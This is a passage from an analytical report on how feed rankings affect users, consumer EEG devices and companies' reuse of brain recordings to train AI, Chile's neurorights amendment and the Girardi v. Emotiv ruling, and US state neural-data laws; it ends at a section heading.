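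The new rankings had no detectable effect on wellbeing. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly when the extension added news or posts that defied stereotypes. Yet adding news was one of the two changes that significantly reduced hostility. A system rewarded only for pleasant reactions might have stopped showing that news. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so changing a feed for a social purpose does not always reduce the time people spend on the platform.

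These rankings changed what the feeds favored, but their rules were fixed and did not adapt to how users felt. The researchers surveyed people while the extension was still running, so the results show that the effect can last through months of exposure, but not that it would continue after the old ranking returned. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the usual feeds.

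The clearest sign of a lasting change comes from an experiment that switched X's whole algorithm on or off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among people already using the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no significant effect on engagement or these views. Neither switch changed wellbeing or hostility between the parties.

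Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference partly through the accounts people follow. The algorithm exposed users to conservative activists, and some users followed them. The team could examine the feeds of a smaller group of users. In that group, people newly assigned to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had stayed on the chronological setting. If they switched the algorithm off, they would still see posts from the accounts they had followed.

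Another possible explanation is that people who choose the chronological feed, which is not X's default, respond differently to new content. Only 24% of participants had been using it. The researchers did not survey opinions again after the experiment ended, so the lasting effect they observed is on whom people follow.

Their result changes how to interpret some earlier findings of no effect. In 2023, Guess and colleagues reported that replacing the Facebook and Instagram algorithms with chronological feeds did not change users' political attitudes. But those users had already been using the algorithms, so any influence may have come earlier. Turning off an algorithm after years of use is a poor way to measure how it changed people's preferences, because it does not restore the preferences they would have had without it.

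### Changing the feed's objective

Only the company that runs a feed can retrain the system that ranks it, although outside researchers can rearrange the feed. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou added users' stated satisfaction to its system's objective. Kuaishou shows a one-tap question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", under some videos. The question appears in about 0.5% of views, and people answer it less than 2% of the time, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. A person who watched 200 videos a day would answer less than once every 50 days on average.

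In ordinary training, clicks and viewing time would swamp so few answers. The team therefore gave the answers their own small part of the model, and trained the whole system to minimize

total loss = behavior loss + λ₁ × satisfaction loss + λ₂ × alignment loss

The first term trains the main ranking to predict which videos people will prefer, based on their behavior. The second trains the separate part to predict which videos people will say they are satisfied with. The third pulls the main ranking toward those satisfaction predictions, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

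The company tested the new model on 5.1% of its main traffic for seven days, in two settings.

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.9% | +0.5% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.7% | −1.1% |
| Viewing time | +0.6% | +0.5% |

Stated satisfaction and engagement therefore rose together, at least for a change this small. But the objective still included behavior, and liking a video is different from being glad to have spent the evening watching. The question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so people who swipe away at once never see it. A week is also too short to show whether the new ranking changed anyone's tastes.

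*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a method for correcting bias in satisfaction data, and the method outperformed Li and colleagues' model in another seven-day test. The paper lists, under user satisfaction, gains in how often people return, watch time, likes, follows, forwards and comments. Li and colleagues had used questionnaires because such behavior doesn't reliably indicate satisfaction.

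The two longest of these trials measured people's reported wellbeing and found no significant change, but none of the trials trained a feed to improve it.

### What might change with bodily signals

These trials did not use bodily signals either, so they can't show how much a sensor would add. A sensor could make the effects stronger. The Facebook experiment and the two browser-extension experiments sorted posts by fixed rules, while a system with a sensor could learn what affects each person and would get a reading for almost every video.

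A rough calculation shows how much selection could do. Suppose a person's reactions to the available posts follow a bell curve, and a system can predict those reactions with a correlation of 0.4. If it shows the half with the highest predictions, the average reaction rises by

0.80 × 0.4 ≈ 0.32 standard deviations

If it shows only the top tenth, the rise is 1.75 × 0.4 ≈ 0.70. For comparison, Twitter's ranking raised readers' anger by 0.27 standard deviations without aiming to. The comparison is loose, because the standard deviations in the audit may also reflect differences between people. Predicting a reaction before someone sees a post is also harder than measuring it afterwards.

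There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect from sensors. Behavior already gives feeds a great deal of information, and EEG added only modestly to predictions about the students' short videos. A sensor can only help a system choose among the available posts, not make those posts more powerful. Even removing more than 90% of the flagged posts from people's feeds on X made those people only about two degrees warmer toward the other party.

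A system rewarded based on bodily signals would favor momentary reactions, which these experiments changed more easily than wellbeing. It could therefore provoke many brief reactions while surveys of wellbeing showed no change. The experiment on X suggests that people would also keep following the accounts they had followed while wearing the sensor, even after they took it off.

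## Consumer devices and what companies do with the data

A feed can learn from bodily signals only if its users wear a sensor or sit in front of a suitable camera. As of the end of 2026, people can pay a few hundred dollars for headphones, headbands or earbuds that record EEG, and many already own a watch or a car that takes other readings of the body. Finding out what the makers do with the recordings is much harder. At least two companies changed their privacy policies only after journalists started asking.

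### What people can buy

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, found that nearly 65% of consumer neurotechnology firms use EEG, because it is portable, safe and exempt from medical device rules.

| Device | What it measures | What it offers the user |
|---|---|---|
| Neurable One headphones | EEG around the ears | Scores for focus, calmness, mental load and wakefulness |
| Muse S Athena headband | EEG on the head, and blood oxygenation using light | Sleep tracking, meditation feedback and help with falling asleep |
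| NextSense earbuds | EEG in the ear | Sound that adapts to deepen sleep or relaxation |
| Emotiv headsets | EEG on the scalp | Brain monitoring for research, work and personal use |
| Meta Neural Band | Muscle activity at the wrist | Control of Meta's display glasses |

The Neurable One headphones went on preorder in October 2026 for $499. *Neurable Launches $499 AI Headphones That Read Brain Waves* (Leong, 2026) describes 12 sensors woven into the ear pads. According to IT之家's *Neurable One头戴式耳机发布* (2026), Neurable processes the readings in its cloud and keeps them for up to 18 months, though users can ask for deletion at any time. A new "capacity" score estimates how much the wearer can focus before burning out. Pero notes that hair can interfere with the sensors, and expects real-time readings to be less reliable than long-term trends.

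Some reviewers have liked these devices. Cooper (2026), in *Neurable One review*, credits the headphones with helping him stay focused. Jones (2026), in *I tested the Muse Sleep Headband*, used the $474 headband for a week and reports going from wired to sleepy in minutes. But each review covers one person who knew what the device was meant to do, and neither includes a comparison with a sham version, so the benefits may come from expecting the device to work rather than from the EEG. According to Techwalla's *Brain Fitness Tracker Claims vs. Evidence*, the Food and Drug Administration treats such devices as low-risk wellness products and does not require makers to prove they are effective before selling them in the United States.

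The wearer does not always choose to wear the device. 虎嗅网's *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026) reports that companies including Emotiv and BrainCo have supplied EEG headbands to monitor workers' attention and students' concentration. Hunterbrook Media's *BrainCo* alleges that BrainCo harvested brain data from schoolchildren and elite athletes. An employer or school that sees a wearer's attention score may want to raise it, even if the wearer does not.

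Meta's wristband, sold with its Ray-Ban Display glasses since September 2025, reads muscle activity so that the wearer can scroll and select with small finger movements. The wearer produces these signals deliberately, so they would give a recommender roughly the same information as clicks.

### Products that respond to the brain

Muse headbands, like the NextSense earbuds, run a closed loop rather than only reporting a score, and have done so for years. ScienceBlog describes an early version that showed people their brain signals in real time so that they could train themselves to be more mindful and focused.

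*I Let a Brain-Scanning Headset 'Prime' My Focus* (Barr, 2026) describes a newer device, a prototype gaming headset from Neurable and HP's HyperX brand. The wearer looks at a field of glowing blue dots while two EEG sensors estimate how focused they are. As stray thoughts fade, the dots contract toward the center of the screen. This takes between 30 seconds and five minutes. Barr did slightly better on a shooting test afterward, but he had already taken the test once and acknowledges that practice may explain the gain. HP had not released the headset as of June 2026.

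In this kind of loop, called neurofeedback, the software follows a fixed rule and the user learns how to make the dots contract. A recommender rewarded for a brain signal would instead learn how to make the user's brain respond. Neurable's plans move some way in that direction. One of its scientists told Barr that the company wants the system to help users remove intrusive thoughts, and its chief executive hopes eventually to "overclock" players' brains by taking them through tasks that help them focus. Players who buy such a headset would presumably share that goal, at least while playing.

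### Faces, voices, eyes and heart rate

Companies can also estimate feelings and attention without recording the brain. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) uses the term "cognitive biometrics" for a wider class of data from which consumer devices can infer what people think, feel and intend.

Garmin's watches estimate stress from heart rate variability. Cameras in many new cars track the driver's eyes and eyelids to detect distraction or drowsiness. Smart Eye, a Swedish supplier of such systems, bought the American company Affectiva in 2021. Affectiva's software analyzes volunteers' facial expressions as they watch advertisements, so that an advertiser can compare versions before releasing one. As with content designed using brain models, the people who eventually see the advertisement are not the ones whose responses were measured.

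Headsets can track gaze closely because the cameras sit inside them. Apple's Vision Pro uses gaze as a pointer, but Apple says it does not share with apps where a person looks before they select something. That rule stops an app from learning which picture held someone's attention.

In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the emotion-inference tool in its face-analysis service, citing the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are. Hume AI, by contrast, promoted a voice interface for other developers in 2024 that would learn from users' reactions and optimize for their happiness and satisfaction. If the product worked as advertised, it would be a commercial system whose objective includes an estimate of how its users feel. A marketing description can't show how much users' tone of voice affected training, or whether anyone became happier.

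Patents are even weaker evidence, because many patented ideas never reach a product. In 2021, Spotify patented a way to infer a listener's emotional state from their voice and use it to recommend music. The company then told campaigners that it had never built the technology into its products and had no plans to do so. Huxiu (虎嗅网) mentions similar efforts by Apple and Meta to put EEG into earbuds or headsets.

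### How Muse recordings became training data

In November 2026, *Science* magazine and the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network published a year-long investigation of companies that collect brain data. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* reports that consumer firms had collected tens of millions of hours of EEG, and that several were using it to train "brain foundation models". These models learn general patterns from many people's recordings, and developers can then adapt them to particular tasks.

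One of these firms was Interaxon, the Canadian maker of Muse. *Muse sleep band users weren't told their brain data was training AI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that Interaxon trained a model on about 50,000 hours of its users' EEG. The company removed names and email addresses first, but its privacy policy did not tell users that their recordings could train AI. According to ScienceBlog, Muse users could once choose whether to share their EEG anonymously for research, so the company clearly could have asked them.

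When *Science* raised the matter, Interaxon's chief marketing officer, Nadia Kumentas, agreed that the company should tell users explicitly. Interaxon then changed its policy to state that it uses de-identified data to train machine-learning models, but by then it had already trained the model. Bradbury notes that removing the influence of particular recordings from a trained model is extremely difficult.

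Emotiv made a larger change after the investigation, saying it would train on de-identified neural data only if users opted in. *同意看睡眠報告不等於授權腦波 穿戴裝置蒐集數千萬小時隱私訓練AI* (許, 2026) reports that the company had used recordings from owners of its high-end devices to train what it calls a Large Brain model. Emotiv had already faced a lawsuit in Chile over a customer's brain data.

Removing names may not make EEG anonymous. Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment in which researchers at Korea University identified people with 88.4% accuracy from EEG recorded at rest. The experiment had only 17 participants, and picking one person out of many thousands would be much harder. Tech Times UK cautions that such findings may not carry over to Muse, which has fewer electrodes than clinical equipment. Still, an earlier version of Emotiv's *Privacy Policy* listed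 EEG data as an example of "non-identifiable information", a classification that the Korean result makes hard to defend as a general rule.

These models may do a lot of good. 許 reports that the startup Piramidal worked with the Cleveland Clinic to develop a seizure detector from more than 4 million hours of EEG, and that it found 90% of seizures in early research. That figure means little without the rate of false alarms. Nobody has shown that Interaxon's model can detect seizures, and a headband may not supply enough information for many tasks. *BrainCodes* (2026) tested several EEG foundation models on recordings from a four-channel Muse. On imagined movement, its own model scored 0.59 and the best rival 0.51 for balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy across the categories. On another Muse task, the leading models' scores were too close to rank them.

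Interaxon disclosed where its training data came from. The reports do not describe the model choosing what anyone sees or hears. But the new policy wording tells users that their data trains AI without specifying what the AI will do, so it would cover both a model that detects seizures and one that predicts which sounds hold a listener's attention.

### What the privacy policies permit

The Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of the brain, had already examined the industry in 2024. *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024) was based on what 30 consumer companies had published about their privacy practices. Genser told Science Friday that about 30 such products were on sale online, so the report covered most of the market at the time.

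Tech Times UK reports that 29 of the 30 companies appeared to have access to their customers' neural data without meaningful limits. 虎嗅网 reports that two-thirds could share data with third parties and that two had already sold brain data. However, a privacy policy can only show that a company reserves the right to sell data, not that it has sold any.

The *Science* investigation included a newer and larger review, covering 57 companies:

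| What the review found | Companies out of 57 |
|---|---|
| Explicitly ruled out selling users' brain data | 6 |
| Allowed brain data to pass to a new owner in an acquisition | More than two-thirds |
| Had a policy that covered only website visitors | 11 |
| Had no privacy policy | 4 |

Fifteen companies, or about a quarter, had no policy covering the data their devices collect (the last two rows combined). The 51 companies that did not rule out selling brain data are not necessarily selling it. The two reviews covered different questions and different groups of companies, so they can't show whether the industry's practices got better or worse in between.

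Neurable's *Privacy Policy* (2024) took effect in August, two years before the Neurable One. In it, the company promises to collect raw EEG only from users who opt in, and not to base marketing messages on their focus scores or brain data. Few commitments in this industry come closer to limiting what a company may do to a person with their brain data.

The promise covers only marketing messages, however. A separate clause lets Neurable use personal information to "personalize your experience with the Services", with no exception for focus scores or brain data. If Neurable added a music recommender to its app, the policy would apparently allow it to choose songs by their effect on the listener's focus. The policy also lets Neurable develop new products with personal information, share de-identified data with third parties, and pass personal information to a buyer. Neurable says that it is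 too small to fall under comprehensive state privacy laws such as California's, and that it offers users certain choices "as a courtesy".

Companies can also change their policies. In *How we keep your data safe*, NextSense promises to notify users before any material change and to ask them to reconfirm their consent if the change affects it. Users could then object to a new use of their recordings, if the company treats that use as a material change.

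Policies are poor evidence of what companies do. Interaxon's old policy did not mention the AI training, and a broad policy may lead readers to suspect uses that never happened. Open Knowledge Foundation's *The neurotech booth at RightsCon that never happened* (2026) describes a project to study the devices' data flows as well as their terms. It reports that the policies are ambiguous and that companies send recordings across borders and reserve rights to use them for other purposes. Monitoring the data that leaves a phone can show where it goes, but not what the company does with it afterwards. Only the company's records, or an inspector with access to its systems, can show whether a model's objective includes a user's brain activity.

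In 2025, three US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate how neurotechnology companies collect, handle and sell brain data, according to ZME Science's *Your brain data for sale*.

### Is any product optimizing content or advertising on these signals?

None of the reviews, policies and investigations described here documents a consumer product that picks videos, songs or advertisements to maximize a reading of the user's brain or body. The closest documented cases are devices for sleep, relaxation and focus, whose buyers want the state the device is designed to produce. It is unclear whether the NextSense earbuds follow fixed rules or learn from each user which sounds work best, and only a device that learns would use the signal as a reward.

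The voice interface Hume AI advertises may be closer to a system rewarded for its users' feelings, but the evidence is the company's own description. ZME Science also mentions devices promoted as improving people's swiping on dating apps. Using a brain signal to help choose whom the app shows next would be the kind of content selection in question, but the promotion alone doesn't show that this happens.

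Everything beyond these cases is speculation for now. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* reports that ethicists worry about what technology companies could learn from unregulated consumer devices. A company that has brain recordings and runs a feed could plausibly combine the two, but the commercial case is still weak because few people wear EEG devices and companies already have plenty of behavioral data for their feeds. Watches and cameras are a more likely route, since far more people already use them. A company could also start with little publicity, because adding heart rate to a recommender's objective would take a software update and, under some existing policies, no new request for consent.

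## Chile's constitutional amendment and the Emotiv case

A company can rewrite its privacy policy, so lasting limits have to come from law. Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution, and the first whose highest court ruled on a consumer device that records it. Both steps grew out of proposals academics made in 2017.

### The rights that academics proposed

Calls for special rights over the mind began in the early 2000s. *On Neurorights*, a 2021 review, traces them to work on "cognitive liberty", which one author defined as "the right and freedom to control one's own consciousness and electrochemical thought process". *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) argued that existing human rights might not be enough to deal with technology that reads or manipulates the brain, and proposed four new ones.

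The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste of Columbia University and his colleagues made a separate proposal the same year, and the Neurorights Foundation now promotes five rights based on it. *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection* lists these alongside the other four. The two lists overlap, and the rights fall roughly into four groups.

| What the right is mainly about | Ienca and Andorno | Yuste and colleagues |
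|---|---|---|
| Who may learn about a person's mind | Mental privacy | Mental privacy |
| Who may change it | Mental integrity, psychological continuity | Personal identity |
| Who decides | Cognitive liberty | Free will |
| Fairness | (no separate right) | Fair access to mental augmentation, protection from bias |

Most of these rights therefore go beyond privacy. *Neurorights*, a 2026 article on Brazil, explains the first list. Mental integrity would prevent outside interventions that harm, alter or exploit a person's neural functioning. Psychological continuity would preserve a person's identity and the coherence of their mental life. Cognitive liberty would let people control their own mental processes, including whether to use or refuse neurotechnology.

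It is less clear whether these rights would cover a video feed. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, from 2025, is about devices that directly alter the brain processes behind mental states, such as stimulating electrodes. A feed changes people through pictures and sound, as films and teachers do. A right limited to electrodes would not cover the feed, but extending it to every outside influence on the brain would forbid far too much.

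Ienca and Andorno's right to mental integrity is narrower, because it covers only interference that is both unsolicited and harmful. The right could apply to the earlier ten-step example, in which the user asked for videos but not to become more excitable. A court would still have to decide whether choosing to use the app counts as soliciting its effects.

### What Chile added to its constitution

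Chilean senator Guido Girardi began working with Yuste in 2019. On 7 October 2020, he and four other senators introduced a constitutional amendment to protect mental integrity against advances in neurotechnology, according to the official legislative history, *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, 2024).

According to *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026), the amendment's sponsors had taken up all five of Yuste's rights, but legislators found it hard to define terms such as "mind" and "thoughts", and none of the five survived as a separate right. The Senate approved the amendment 37–0 in principle and 39–0 in detail. The lower house approved it in principle 143–0, with one abstention.

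The president signed the resulting law, Law 21.383, on 14 October 2021. Chile's official gazette, the Diario Oficial, published it as *Ley Núm. 21.383* (2021) on 25 October. The law adds a paragraph of two sentences, each with a different function, to Article 19, number 1, which already guaranteed the right to life and to physical and mental integrity.

The amendment's first sentence requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect life and "physical and mental integrity". It doesn't mention the brain or any particular technology, so it could apply to a feed that learns from clicks as well as to an EEG headset.

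The second sentence requires Congress to legislate the requirements, conditions and restrictions for using science and technology on people. The legislation must especially protect "brain activity, as well as the information coming from it". Because the wording lists the activity and the information separately, Congress could use it to restrict what companies do to a person's brain activity as well as what they do with recordings of it. But the sentence itself sets no restrictions, and it does not define brain activity, require consent, name a regulator or provide a penalty.

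The special protection also covers only the brain, so someone challenging a system rewarded for a viewer's heart rate or facial expression would have to rely on the general guarantee of mental integrity.

### The bill that was meant to supply the rules

The senators' companion bill, number 13.828-19, would have supplied much of this detail. It would have regulated neurotechnology and required strict, specific consent before anyone used it on a person. It would also have brought neuroscience under Law 20.120, the 2006 statute on research with human beings.

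Doctors and researchers objected that the bill defined neurotechnology too broadly. Belisario and colleagues review their arguments. The definition could have covered deep brain stimulation, electroconvulsive therapy and brain monitoring during surgery. A consent rule without exceptions could have delayed emergency treatment after a stroke. It could also have kept brain-computer interfaces from patients who cannot give consent, including some who have no other way to communicate.

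Pablo López-Silva of the University of Valparaíso raised the question of who is responsible when someone gives informed consent to a change in their brain and then suffers serious psychological harm. A law built around consent does not settle this. The same question would arise if a person agreed to let a consumer app optimize their excitement and was worse off a year later.

Five years after the amendment, Chile's constitution requires legislation on brain activity, but the bill that the amendment's sponsors wrote to carry it out is still pending. Belisario and colleagues think Congress is unlikely to revive it.

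### Girardi against Emotiv

Girardi, by then a former senator, tested the amendment himself. He ordered an Insight, a wireless EEG headset, from the website of the San Francisco company Emotiv, and received it on 21 March 2022. To use it, he created an account on Emotiv's cloud service and installed its software, accepting the company's terms both times. He chose the free licence instead of the paid "PRO" version, so he could not export or import recordings of his brain activity, but Emotiv stored them in its cloud.

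Girardi then brought a *recurso de protección*, or constitutional protection action. Under Article 20 of Chile's constitution, a person can ask a court of appeals for urgent help when an illegal or arbitrary act violates or threatens certain rights. The procedure is quick and has no full trial, and the court can order whatever it thinks necessary to restore the person's rights. Since a threat is enough, he did not need to prove that anyone had misused his recordings.

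He listed six risks:

- someone could identify him from the recordings;
- hackers could steal them;
- others could reuse them without permission;
- companies could trade in them;
- the data could serve for digital surveillance;
- Emotiv could collect data for purposes he had not agreed to.

He also complained that Emotiv kept brain data for scientific and historical research even after a user closed their account.

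Emotiv replied that these dangers were hypothetical and would apply to any online service that handles personal data. It said Girardi had expressly consented, could withdraw his consent at any time, and had never asked to do so. The company said it used only fully anonymized recordings for research, which Chilean law treated as statistics rather than personal data.

The Santiago Court of Appeals asked public agencies for their views. The Public Health Institute answered that the headset did not need its authorization, because it was not a medical device that had to be registered. The customs service said the headset needed an import certificate and that it had found none. The court ruled against Girardi on 24 May 2023 (Rodriguez Astudillo, *Tratamiento de los Neurodatos en Chile*).

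The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 9 August 2023. It called the new constitutional paragraph a direct mandate of protection and made two main arguments.

The first issue was the reuse of data for research. Law 20.120 requires anyone doing scientific research on a person to obtain that person's prior, express, free and informed consent. The judges held that Emotiv could not avoid this requirement by anonymizing the recordings, or infer consent to research from the terms Girardi had accepted as a customer. It needed his specific consent, which had to identify the purpose of the research.

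The second concerned the sale of the device. The judges reasoned that electrical activity in the brain was once wholly private and that only doctors dealt with it. They concluded that the relevant authority should examine such a technology before a company may sell it in Chile. Emotiv had sold the Insight without all the relevant authorizations and without a study by the health authority. On that basis, the court found violations of mental and physical integrity (Article 19, number 1) and privacy (number 4).

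Girardi did not get everything he had asked for.

| What Girardi requested | What the Supreme Court ordered |
|---|---|
| Emotiv must delete his brain data | Emotiv must delete it without further procedure |
| Emotiv must stop selling the Insight in Chile until it changes its privacy policy | The health and customs authorities must evaluate the device and take whatever action the law requires |
| Emotiv must change that policy for users in Chile | No direct order, but the authorities must ensure that data handling follows the law |

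The order set no deadline for the evaluation and no criteria beyond existing law. This was awkward for the Public Health Institute, which had already told the courts that the headset needed no authorization. Some Chilean lawyers objected that the judges had used an urgent procedure, meant for one person's complaint, to change the rules for selling a product to everyone.

The ruling attracted attention abroad, and an Italian law journal devoted a special issue to neurorights the following year. Its effect on Emotiv's wider practices is less clear. The company did not announce its opt-in rule for AI training until November 2026, more than three years after the judges ruled that accepting a product's terms is not consent to research.

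### Did the court rule on influence over the mind?

The court mentioned mental integrity, but its decision was about recording people, reusing the recordings, and selling a device that no health authority had examined. All six of Girardi's risks concerned data, and the judges did not find that Emotiv had changed what he thought or felt. Cornejo-Plaza et al. (2024), who analyze the ruling, describe Emotiv's products as "neuroenhancement", which would make the products' effect on the user relevant, but the court treated the headset as a recording device.

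Parts of the reasoning in the Emotiv judgment could still matter in a case about influence. The judges found a violation of mental integrity without evidence that anyone had suffered psychological harm. A future claimant might cite this to argue that a system rewarded for exciting people threatens their mental integrity before anyone can measure the damage. The argument would be new, though, and Chilean judgments formally bind only the case they decide.

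The demand for prior evaluation could reach further than the rule on consent. An authority that examined earbuds and their app together could ask what the app is optimized to do and whether it changes its users over time. But the court did not tell the authorities to ask these questions, and a health agency reviewing a headset might check only its electrical safety and data handling.

The ruling's remedies also depend on there being a device and a user, so they would not help someone in Chile who watched videos designed with an encoding model trained on data from volunteers elsewhere.

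### The new data protection law

Chile's Congress has also rewritten the country's general privacy statute. The new rules, published in Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.719* (2024), were due to take effect on 1 December 2026. In November, Congress approved a bill to postpone them until 15 October 2027, partly because the agency that will enforce them did not exist yet, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reports that the bill also brings forward the appointment of the agency's council. Senado de Chile's earlier report, *Protección de datos personales* (2026), says the aim was to delay companies' duties without changing their substance.

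The law applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Chile or monitor their behavior there, so it would cover a company like Emotiv. An EEG recording linked to an identifiable person is clearly personal data. Sensitive data normally requires express consent, but it is uncertain whether an EEG recording qualifies, because neither the definition of sensitive data nor the articles that regulate it mention the brain.

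EEG could qualify in three ways, none of them certain:

- **Biometric data.** The law limits this category to characteristics that allow or confirm unique identification, such as fingerprints, irises and voices. An app that uses EEG to estimate enjoyment is not trying to identify anyone, though a lawyer could point to experiments that recognized people from their EEG.
- **Health data.** A recording that reveals epilepsy would fit. A score for how absorbed someone is in a video might not.
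- **Biological profile.** The law's examples are genetic, proteomic and metabolic data. The list is open, so the agency could add brain activity, and perhaps heart rate.

Under Article 16 bis, a company may use data on health or biological profile only for purposes that Chile's health laws provide for, even with the person's consent. If the agency put EEG data in either category, a company could apparently not use it to choose entertainment. The article also generally bans the use of such data collected in a workplace, school or sports setting, which would restrict the attention-monitoring headbands that some employers and schools have tried.

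If EEG is only ordinary personal data, companies have much more freedom to use it. They could do so with ordinary consent, or without consent when they need the data to perform a contract or have a legitimate interest that does not affect the person's rights. The law presumes that consent is not free when a company demands data that its service does not need, but it exempts services that ask for nothing in return except consent to use data. A free video app might therefore require users to let it use their brain readings.

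Other provisions bear more directly on what the system optimizes. People may refuse automated decisions, including profiling, that significantly affect them, and companies must publish information about the logic and expected consequences of such decisions. In principle, the publication requirement could force a company to disclose that it ranks videos by their predicted effect on a viewer's arousal. But the right to refuse does not apply if the person has expressly consented or the decision is necessary for a contract. It is also hard to argue that one video significantly affects a viewer, even if thousands together do. The law does not prohibit a company from rewarding a system for changing users' feelings.

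The new statute may be more permissive about research than the Supreme Court was. It treats irreversibly anonymized data as no longer personal, and it recognizes a legitimate interest in scientific studies that serve the public interest. The judges in the Emotiv case required specific consent for research even with anonymized recordings. They relied on Law 20.120, a separate statute, so that requirement could still apply. A company might avoid it, however, by describing commercial model training as product development instead of scientific research.

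### The dispute over new rights

Critics of the amendment accept that the mind deserves protection but doubt that Chile needed new constitutional wording. Belisario and colleagues point out that the constitution already protected mental integrity, privacy and freedom of conscience, and that statutes already regulated research, medical consent and personal data. They argue that a machine that reads thoughts would threaten the existing right to privacy without changing what that right means, just as a new weapon threatens the right to life without changing its meaning. They regard neurorights in Chile as more of a political tool than a legal protection, and take the near-unanimous votes as a sign that Congress barely debated the substance.

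Legal scholar Christoph Bublitz questions who should design neurorights. He values neuroscientists' contribution but warns against confusing their knowledge of the brain with expertise in regulating it. *Acerca de la necesidad de proteger constitucionalmente la actividad e información cerebral* (Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák, 2021) critically examined Chile's amendment in the year it passed. In *On the convenience of including neurorights in the Constitution*, López-Silva and Madrid ask whether such protections belong in a constitution or in ordinary legislation, which Congress can revise more easily as technology changes.

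López-Silva also objects, on more philosophical grounds, that it is a mistake to attribute a person's emotions and choices to an organ. A law that protects the brain instead of the person may therefore protect the wrong thing. This objection matters in practice for body signals, because a person has the same interest in not being manipulated whichever organ the sensor measures.

Advocates reply that general rights don't protect people reliably enough. Amunátegui Perelló (2025) argues in *Neurotecnologías y neuroderechos* that the technology itself makes neurorights necessary. According to *A Latin American perspective on neurodiplomacy*, Ienca and Andorno defended their four rights using criteria from the legal scholar Philip Alston. Under these criteria, a new human right should be fundamentally valuable, fit with existing international law, be precise enough to create duties, and have a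 good chance of wide agreement. The votes in Chile support the prospect of wide agreement, but legislators' failure to agree on what a mind is counts against precision.

The Emotiv case partly supports each side. The Supreme Court cited the amendment before any other rule, and the amendment may have encouraged the judges to take an unfamiliar harm seriously. But the research consent argument rested on a 2006 statute, and one of the two rights Emotiv violated was the older right to privacy. The judges could probably have ordered the deletion without the amendment. The Court of Appeals had the same amendment available and still ruled against Girardi.

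As an intermediate position, governments could reshape existing rights, or courts could interpret them more broadly as technology develops. The advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council leans toward broader interpretation, according to *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*. For systems that optimize a person's inner state, that approach would cover every kind of signal, including clicks. But companies would not know what they may build until a court ruled, and a court can rule only after someone notices the influence and sues.

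### Constitutional measures elsewhere

Brazil has followed Chile most closely. In 2023, senators proposed a federal amendment to protect mental integrity and the transparency of algorithms, and the state of Rio Grande do Sul added a protection for mental integrity to its constitution. Because the federal proposal covers algorithms as well as the mind, it addresses optimization more directly than Chile's amendment, which emphasizes brain activity. However, a right to transparency would mainly let people learn what a system is rewarded for, without restricting what it can be rewarded for.

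## Neural-data laws in the US states

Between April 2024 and September 2026, six US states enacted seven laws on neural data. Most of these states added it to statutes that already imposed duties on companies and let officials enforce them, whereas Chile began with a constitutional right and still lacks the statute meant to give it detail. Five of the seven laws make neural data a kind of sensitive data under a general privacy law. Montana put it in a genetic privacy law, and one of Vermont's two laws is a declaration of rights.

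Legislators passed the early laws almost unanimously. The Neurorights Foundation's briefing note *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* lists votes of 61–1 and 34–0 in Colorado and 76–0 and 38–0 in California. Connecticut's act met more opposition, with 15 votes against it in the House, but it also dealt with online gambling and social media.

| Law | What counts as neural data | Treatment of inferences | Who must comply | Main duty | Who enforces it | In force |
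|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, HB 24-1058 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, perhaps only if used for identification | Some sensitive inferences need consent | Organizations with data on over 100,000 people a year, or 25,000 if they profit from selling data | Get consent | Attorney general and district attorneys | August 2024 |
| California, SB 1223 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system | Excludes data inferred from nonneural information | Businesses with revenue over $25 million, data on 100,000 residents or households, or half their revenue from selling data | Let people limit some uses | Privacy agency and attorney general | January 2025 |
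| Montana, SB 163 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system | Excludes "downstream physical effects" | Organizations that offer genetic tests or handle genetic data | Get express consent | Attorney general | October 2025 |
| Connecticut, Public Act 25-113 | Measurements of the central nervous system | No exclusion in the definition | Most businesses that handle any sensitive data | Get consent and show necessity | Attorney general | July 2026 |
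| Vermont, Act 101 | No definition | No rule | Nobody named | None | Nobody named | May 2026 |
| Vermont, S.71 | Measurements of the central nervous system | No exclusion in the definition | Organizations with sensitive data on 3,000 residents, or any personal data on 35,000 | Get consent and show necessity | Attorney general | January 2028 |
| Delaware, HB 380 | Neural data, as a new category | Sensitive if they reveal a sensitive category | Organizations with data on 10,000 residents, or 5,000 if over 20% of revenue comes from selling data | Get consent and show necessity; strict limits on sales | Attorney general | January 2027 |

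### What counts as neural data

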